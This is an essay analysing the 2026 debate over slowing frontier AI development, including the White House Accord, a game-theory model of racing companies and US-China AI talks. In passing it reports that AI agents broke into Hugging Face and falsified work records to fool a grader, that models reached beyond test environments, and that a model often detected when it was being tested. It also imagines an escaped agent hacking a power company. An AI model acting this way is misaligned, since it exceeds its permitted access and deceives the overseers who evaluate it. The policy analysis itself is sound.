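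Commanders also want to keep control of their weapons. A weapon that can rewrite its mission or that nobody can switch off might continue an attack after a ceasefire. The December draft's rules on deactivation and self-modification would guard against this and would barely slow a careful army.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident. If one side's system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires, the other side's system may fire back within seconds, before either commander knows what has happened. A slower human decision would have left time to notice the mistake. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution listed miscalculation and escalation among the risks of these weapons. A state that restrains its own systems is still exposed to its rival's, which gives it a reason to want a reciprocal limit.

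These reasons help explain why Russia and the United States endorse human control but resist rules about it. Both can adopt whatever precautions they find useful without a treaty. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American negotiators in March 2026 refused to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. Keeping precautions voluntary lets a government drop them in an emergency, but gives its rivals no assurance that it won't.

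### A competition without a finish line

Few people expect the race for autonomous weapons to produce one permanent winner, which is what people who fear losing the race to superintelligence imagine. In 2023, Just Security named ten countries that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, including Iran, Turkey and South Korea. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that some of these weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even build. An army with better drones this year may lose its advantage next year, when its enemies copy them.

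In some ways this should make rules easier to accept. The gap between winning and losing is smaller, because a state that comes second can catch up. The competition also continues indefinitely, so the threat of later retaliation can deter cheating better than it could in a race to superintelligence. Since these weapons spread easily, even the strongest powers have reason to restrict their sale.

Other differences make an agreement on autonomous weapons harder to reach. In the worked example of a race between two states, the result depended on the size of the danger relative to the prize gap. Autonomous weapons could kill many civilians, but few governments think they could end humanity, so the danger is smaller, as is the prize. A state can retaliate only if it detects cheating, and software makes cheating hard to detect. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover the two leading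 competitors in frontier AI but leave out most of the countries that can build an armed drone.

The disadvantage of a limit is also immediate. Russia is fighting in Ukraine now, and it could lose ground within weeks if a rule weakened its drones. Fear of losing the next battle can be reason enough for a state to reject a limit, even if it doesn't believe that the first state to master these weapons will gain lasting dominance.

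States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. Løvold thinks they now have to. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so the treaty would limit countries such as Austria and Ireland but not the strongest military powers. Their support suggests that some states would accept a one-sided limit if they thought the weapons were wrong or unreliable enough, but neither country is competing to lead in military AI.

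## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development and the White House Accord

Austria and Ireland can support limits on autonomous weapons without giving up much, because neither is trying to lead in military AI. Anthropic, by contrast, was a leading AI company when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Seventeen days later, President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on AI safety that did not mention the speed of development.

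### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Amodei was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes. In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on hacking tasks. The AI agents began communicating through a shared software repository, and together they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered the records of their work to fool the automated grader. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group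 of agents with the same tendencies might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence that companies' safeguards can fail, especially since Anthropic and others had reported milder incidents. The forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's judgement about how fast capabilities will grow.

Amodei thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used it well.

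Many people in the industry had already said that they could not slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted a July letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

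### Three steps, and how far the lead allows them to go

Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

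Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Admitting evaluators slows a company's work only slightly, and it would let outsiders check any later promise to slow down. An agreement among companies is harder to arrange because competitors who jointly limit their output may break antitrust law. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver.

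Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, he accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. He therefore combined pacing with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures as restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation.

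Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That lead is too short to absorb a two-year delay. If the United States must never fall behind, Amodei can get the time he wants only if China slows down too, whether because it agrees to, runs short of chips, or has less American work to copy.

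The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It places his plan in the Subversion world of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. It points out that the laggard in that model stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident information with Beijing. Chip restrictions might still give the United States more room to slow down, but they give Chinese leaders no new reason to think that AI is dangerous.

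### Support from rivals and opposition in Washington

Amodei's main competitors backed him. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and adds that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

Trump opposed the idea within two days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and repeated the line in capitals. He also claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

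Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". This is the strongest form of the first-mover belief, because it makes the gap between the prizes for winning and losing as wide as possible. Yet he had reportedly supported the order on reviewing frontier models that Trump refused to sign in May. Someone who thinks losing the race would be a disaster can still want the government to test American models, as long as testing doesn't make the country lose its lead.

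House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He also opposed a moratorium, although Amodei hadn't proposed one, and wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they feared lawsuits if one of their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that Anthropic could delay its own training without a law, and it later did. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals while the industry remains almost as dangerous.

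Other critics suspected Amodei's motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. *The American Conservative* called the plan a cartel that would protect established companies, since start-ups can't afford to comply with heavy regulation. It also objected to the evaluators. METR, which investigated the OpenAI incident, says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister.

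These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the plan is bad. A speed limit could preserve Anthropic's position and also make AI safer. A limit that applied only to the most advanced developers would barely affect a start-up until it had nearly caught up. The objection to the evaluators is easier to answer, because a government agency could choose and pay them.

Bauschard criticised a different part of the essay, Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not shown how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If the danger is smaller than Amodei thinks, the United States could safely slow down by more than he proposed.

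### What a slowdown would do to the American lead

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how heavily Chinese progress relies on American work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely.

Epoch AI measured the gap of six to seven months. ChinaTalk takes the longer figure from IFP, a Washington think tank, which estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that lead, 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

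ChinaTalk thinks followers gain a little more than this. They can buy the training data and practice tasks that American companies used, a few months later and at a much lower price, copy methods that others have already proved, and steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, they have to slow down too or do more of the work themselves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same argument for starting with American rules, since Chinese companies would then have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

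#### A limit on compute

IFP's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the American lead over China a limit on compute would use up. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, and if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their compute would then lose about three months of a seven-month lead, even if China kept following them as effectively as before. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose almost all of it. ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up only part of the lead therefore holds for moderate limits but not for severe ones.

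#### How much following is worth

One of ChinaTalk's own adjustments makes its estimate less certain. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, bringing it to nine. If compute alone should produce a 13-month lead, then following American companies has shortened the lead by only four months, not 6.5, and an American slowdown would hold China back less than ChinaTalk expects. Alternatively, IFP's 13-month estimate may be too low, and China would be more than 15 months behind on its own. IFP based its estimate on evidence that ChinaTalk calls scarce, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. That evidence is not enough to decide between these possibilities.

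Chinese companies might also depend less on American work than ChinaTalk believes, if they have found ways to do more with fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If these safeguards last, China should fall further behind regardless of what Washington does. The United States would have more room to slow down, but doing so would slow China less, because China would already have lost much of the benefit of following American companies.

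ChinaTalk is unsure that they will last. Resellers give Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. The sequence of actions Claude takes when a programmer uses it also remains visible, so Chinese companies can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

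#### Timing and automated research

A follower keeps its pace for a while after the leader slows down. If it is seven months behind, it still has seven months of American work to learn from, so it would close part of the gap before running out of work to copy. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* assumed a six-month lag, and in it the follower needed 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

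ChinaTalk's estimate is least reliable for automated AI research, the kind of progress that worries Amodei most. IFP's calculation relies on the past relationship between compute and capability, which automated research could change. If a rule stopped only American companies from using AI to improve AI, a Chinese company with good enough models of its own could continue to automate its research without copying anyone. The American lead would then shrink faster than past experience suggests.

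By these estimates, American companies have room to slow down by a few months, particularly if they delay releases and don't cut compute, but not by a year or two unless China slows down by almost as much.

### The White House Accord

On 26 September Trump was still refusing to put "brakes" on AI. Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of controls and audits:

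- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors

Three of the companies, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recent reasons to want such controls because each had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

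Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, but Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so companies will work out standards at regular meetings. Companies don't have to publish their audit results and face no penalty for breaking their promises.

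In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. But an evaluator with an employee's access may notice things that an auditor who tests a list of controls would miss. An auditor may also be reluctant to upset a client that pays well. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

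The accord contains nothing like Amodei's limits on the rate of progress. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. These terms make it easy to see why Trump signed. He could believe that the winner of the race would take everything and still accept audits, because audits wouldn't make any company wait.

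### A model of three competing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models whether audits like these would slow a race between companies. In the model, three identical companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its compute between making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A company that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Going slower usually makes a catastrophe less likely, because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous AI arrives.

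Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a racing company will accept it:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, here 3. The discount rate r, 0.25 per cent a month, measures how much they prefer earlier profits. The prize is a share π of the industry's final value, here half, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start gives a company 2.5 times a rival's odds.

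With these numbers, a month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by about 8.3 per cent to be worthwhile for a racing company. If one rule bound all three companies, 0.25 per cent would be enough. A racing company needs a larger reduction partly because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Its model assigns the rest to its rivals. The company also fears losing the prize, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points. A common rule removes this fear because no company gains on another.

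The racing companies finish in 18 months. Under the common rule that is best for the three companies together, they take 69. The model gives these chances of catastrophe:

| Situation | Compute used to increase capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each spends 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One company almost stops and two keep racing | 35% at the two rivals | 57% |
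| A common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

#### Audits and restraint by one company

In the model, the accord can make AI safer but can't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up. Gan tests this by raising every company's spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute. The chance of catastrophe falls by 21 percentage points, but the companies put all their remaining compute into capabilities and race faster. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would also speed up, which would undo about a quarter to a third of the improvement. The accord doesn't require companies to spend more on safety, so its real effect could be smaller.

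Restraint by one company achieves about 27 per cent of what a common rule would. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but the company has to give up nearly all its capabilities research. By the model's formula, its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. A company that slows down only slightly may not influence its rivals. With Gan's numbers, they keep the same pace, and if the prize were smaller, they would speed up. A company that followed Sacks's advice to go ahead without permission would therefore make a large sacrifice for a limited gain.

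Competition gets worse with more companies. Two would put 11 per cent of their compute into capabilities, while four or five would put in 95 per cent. Gan cites a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies decide how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if they can hide what their systems can do, so evaluators could also help by assuring each company that its rivals had nothing hidden.

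Publishing every discovery immediately would also slow the companies in Gan's model to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But Chinese companies would receive the same discoveries, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals.

#### What the model assumes

Gan's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capabilities, and chose the value of κ that produced this split. The speed of the race is therefore assumed, and Gan used the model to compare it with the pace under a common rule.

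The comparison depends on the inputs. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, so the companies still race too fast, but the gap is much smaller. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the companies spend half their compute on capabilities, so the calculation fails. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys didn't ask about development at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but they show that the 75 per cent figure is far from settled.

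A common rule that lasted 69 months would delay American companies by more than four years, several times any estimate of their lead over China. No government that feared China would accept that delay unilaterally. The 12-month limit is more realistic and achieves about 40 per cent of the full rule's reduction in risk. Even 12 months is longer than the current lead, so the United States would depend on China slowing down as well.

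The model also gives some support to the critics who call pacing a cartel, because Gan defines the common rule as the one that maximises the companies' joint profits. But the companies protect those profits partly by avoiding a catastrophe that would harm everyone else too. Gan doesn't count that harm to the public, or what customers lose while they wait for better AI, so the model can't show which pace would be best for society. Antitrust law could be an obstacle even for the accord. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

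### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies reflect the fear of slowing down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blog said Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse.

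Such clauses turn a unilateral limit into a reciprocal one, which is a sensible response to an assurance game. But a single careless company can release all the others from their promises. If three companies have these clauses and a fourth has no safeguards, the other three can drop theirs too.

The clauses would do more good if they were precise. A competitor that knew exactly which release would make OpenAI drop a safeguard might avoid that release, because a less careful OpenAI would endanger the competitor too. If each company decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, it can use the clause to excuse something it already wanted to do.

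Companies sometimes slow down without waiting for others. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, which is plausible, though OpenAI may also have judged the remaining risk acceptable.

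### Amodei's second essay

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he proposed a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and would slow frontier development more generally. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed, unlike the moratorium on state laws that Congress rejected in 2025.

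Amodei still opposed a pause. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China. A treaty that Washington could verify should change his mind if China is the main obstacle, but not if he thinks the benefits of AI are worth the risk anyway.

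#### A waiting period for new models

The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. During that time, people could study the model, but the company could not use it to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

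The comparison is good because the rule would slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most. During the wait, a company could still use its older models. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20 per cent faster. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 75 with the new one, so a 90-day wait would lose them 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 45.

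Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and the difference may show how much less delay a company will accept when its rivals face no limit.

#### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it became better at detecting misuse.

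Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay, because outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, so the delay was not new in November. The blog accepted that the company had probably moved something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

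The evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could in principle confirm such a delay. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Rivals still have to rely largely on Anthropic's word that it is waiting.

Rivals showed little sign of waiting too. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, told Amodei's readers to worry about the regulators as well. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

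The six-week delay applied to one stage of work at one company, Anthropic. Six weeks is less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, and other American companies were still moving ahead, so the delay could hardly help China overtake the United States. It also gave governments and other companies little extra time to prepare, although Anthropic's engineers gained six weeks to improve the company's security.

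## Talks between the United States and China on AI limits

An American slowdown of more than a few months would need China's cooperation. In 2026 the two governments began talking about AI regularly. By late November they had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to an American official, to keep people involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to develop AI more slowly. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month.

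### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later new rules covered most of those too. Shortly before the first rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

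Export controls on chips slow a rival without its consent, and their main cost to the country that imposes them is lost sales. Someone who believes in a first-mover advantage therefore has good reason to support these controls while opposing safety rules.

The controls have never been a complete ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump suggested that China might get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Selling only older chips lets China keep progressing while the United States stays ahead.

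Chinese companies had also been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a 16 November rule that requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

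Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Trump acknowledged this the next day, saying, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent thought the Chinese chip industry was "probably many years behind". If both men are right, the controls hold China back now but make it more independent later.

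It matters to Beijing that safer behaviour wouldn't end these controls. A Chinese company could test every model perfectly and still be unable to buy the newest chips. It is therefore reasonable to infer that Washington cares about China's position in the race as well as about particular dangers. This helps explain why many Chinese commentators read Amodei's slowdown proposal as an attempt to contain China.

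### Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate

In China's official response on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and that all sides should promote its open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would accept a slower pace.

Experts quoted in the state newspaper *Global Times* were blunter. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University said AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Xin also complained that Washington was so worried about China that it risked neglecting safety, a criticism many American supporters of regulation would share.

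Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because staying ahead was getting harder. "No company will actually slow down," Ma predicted. Anthropic's six-week training delay counts somewhat against his prediction. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, said that Americans expect other countries "to do to them what they would do to others".

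These experts don't speak for the government, and a state newspaper chose which of them to quote. Other Chinese scholars were more hopeful. An article published by Fudan University (2026) after the two presidents met in May called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

Foreign Minister Wang Yi also asked for more cooperation on AI when he met American visitors on 13 November. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that he opposed treating technology too readily as a matter of security or politics. Chip controls are the most obvious example. So Chinese officials support cooperation on AI safety but object to American chip policy, and the experts in *Global Times* also suspect that an American safety proposal may be chip policy under another name.

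### Do Chinese leaders hold a first-mover belief?

Chinese leaders think that being early in AI matters. The opening sentence of China's 2017 national AI plan lists building the country's "first-mover advantage" in AI as one of the plan's purposes. In 2018 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI was strategically important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition.

China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. Those goals don't imply that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Being early can matter in markets and technical standards, but a country that loses that contest could still recover.

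The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, gives further reason to doubt that idea. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services, and sets targets for the use of new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

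Specialists disagree about how much to conclude from such documents. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, argue that China is pursuing AGI, partly through approaches that Americans overlook because they concentrate on language models. One is AI that learns by acting in the physical world. In their view, putting AI into factories and city services can be a way to build more general systems, so a plan about adoption doesn't rule out larger ambitions.

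In China, DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going beyond it to superintelligence. The government may let them try without sharing their expectations. It may also emphasise adoption because China is short of chips and can't currently win a contest to train the largest model. If so, its priorities could change once China has more chips.

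The documents support the view that Chinese leaders hold a mild first-mover belief, expecting early success in AI to bring wealth, influence and independence from American suppliers. There is much less evidence that they expect a decisive strategic advantage. Leaders with the mild belief would see a smaller gap between winning and losing the race, so they would have less reason to accept danger for the sake of speed. But they would still dislike a cap on compute, because the AI Plus plan needs a great deal of it to run models for ordinary users.

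### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The two countries had already accepted one limit on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement followed talks between their officials in Geneva that May.

The limit on AI's role in nuclear decisions didn't slow AI development in either country, since neither had to train a smaller model, delay a product or admit an inspector. American policy already required a person to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so for the United States the statement changed only China's public position. Because the limit didn't slow either country down, their willingness to accept it depended little on how much they expected to gain from winning the AI race or how close their rival was.

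The statement had limited effect because it required so little of either country. It created no means of verification, and it left both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack. A president who controls the launch decision can still make a terrible one if software mistakes a flock of birds for missiles. The statement also didn't lead quickly to larger agreements. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said then that they wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, which is a goal the two governments can share without conceding anything to each other.

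### The September summit

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new dialogue in the United States in September, just before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing the round as part of the two countries' trade talks.

The people discussing AI incidents also deal with tariffs, so they can offer concessions on one issue in exchange for concessions on the other. This makes some bargains easier, but it also means that trade disputes can disrupt the safety talks. In 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere.

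Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that he told Trump both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control". Xi didn't specify who should control what, so people who want a treaty on superintelligence and people who want only a promise about weapons could both agree with him.

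At the summit, the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits in another round of their dialogue by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" throughout its report on the same agreements, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

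#### What an incident channel can do

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Such a break-in is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it, and sending it wouldn't slow any company's research.

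Reporting an AI system's escape could still embarrass a government, because it would be admitting that its safeguards failed and may reveal what its newest systems can do. Each side will be tempted to stay silent and hope the other never finds out. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments would need to settle these questions before an incident, when neither has anything to hide.

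A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The September summit addressed this problem too. The two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

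#### Trump's refusal to open up

On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese AI efforts because the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He added that some people said two years. Most public measurements put the lead at under a year.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objected on different grounds. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Unlike Trump's objection, his would not weaken if the American lead disappeared, because he was worried about who makes the rules. He might accept an agreement between the two governments that needed no international body, such as the incident channel.

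### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed account of the American aims. He expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

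Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official account relayed in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi again called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. But the next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super".

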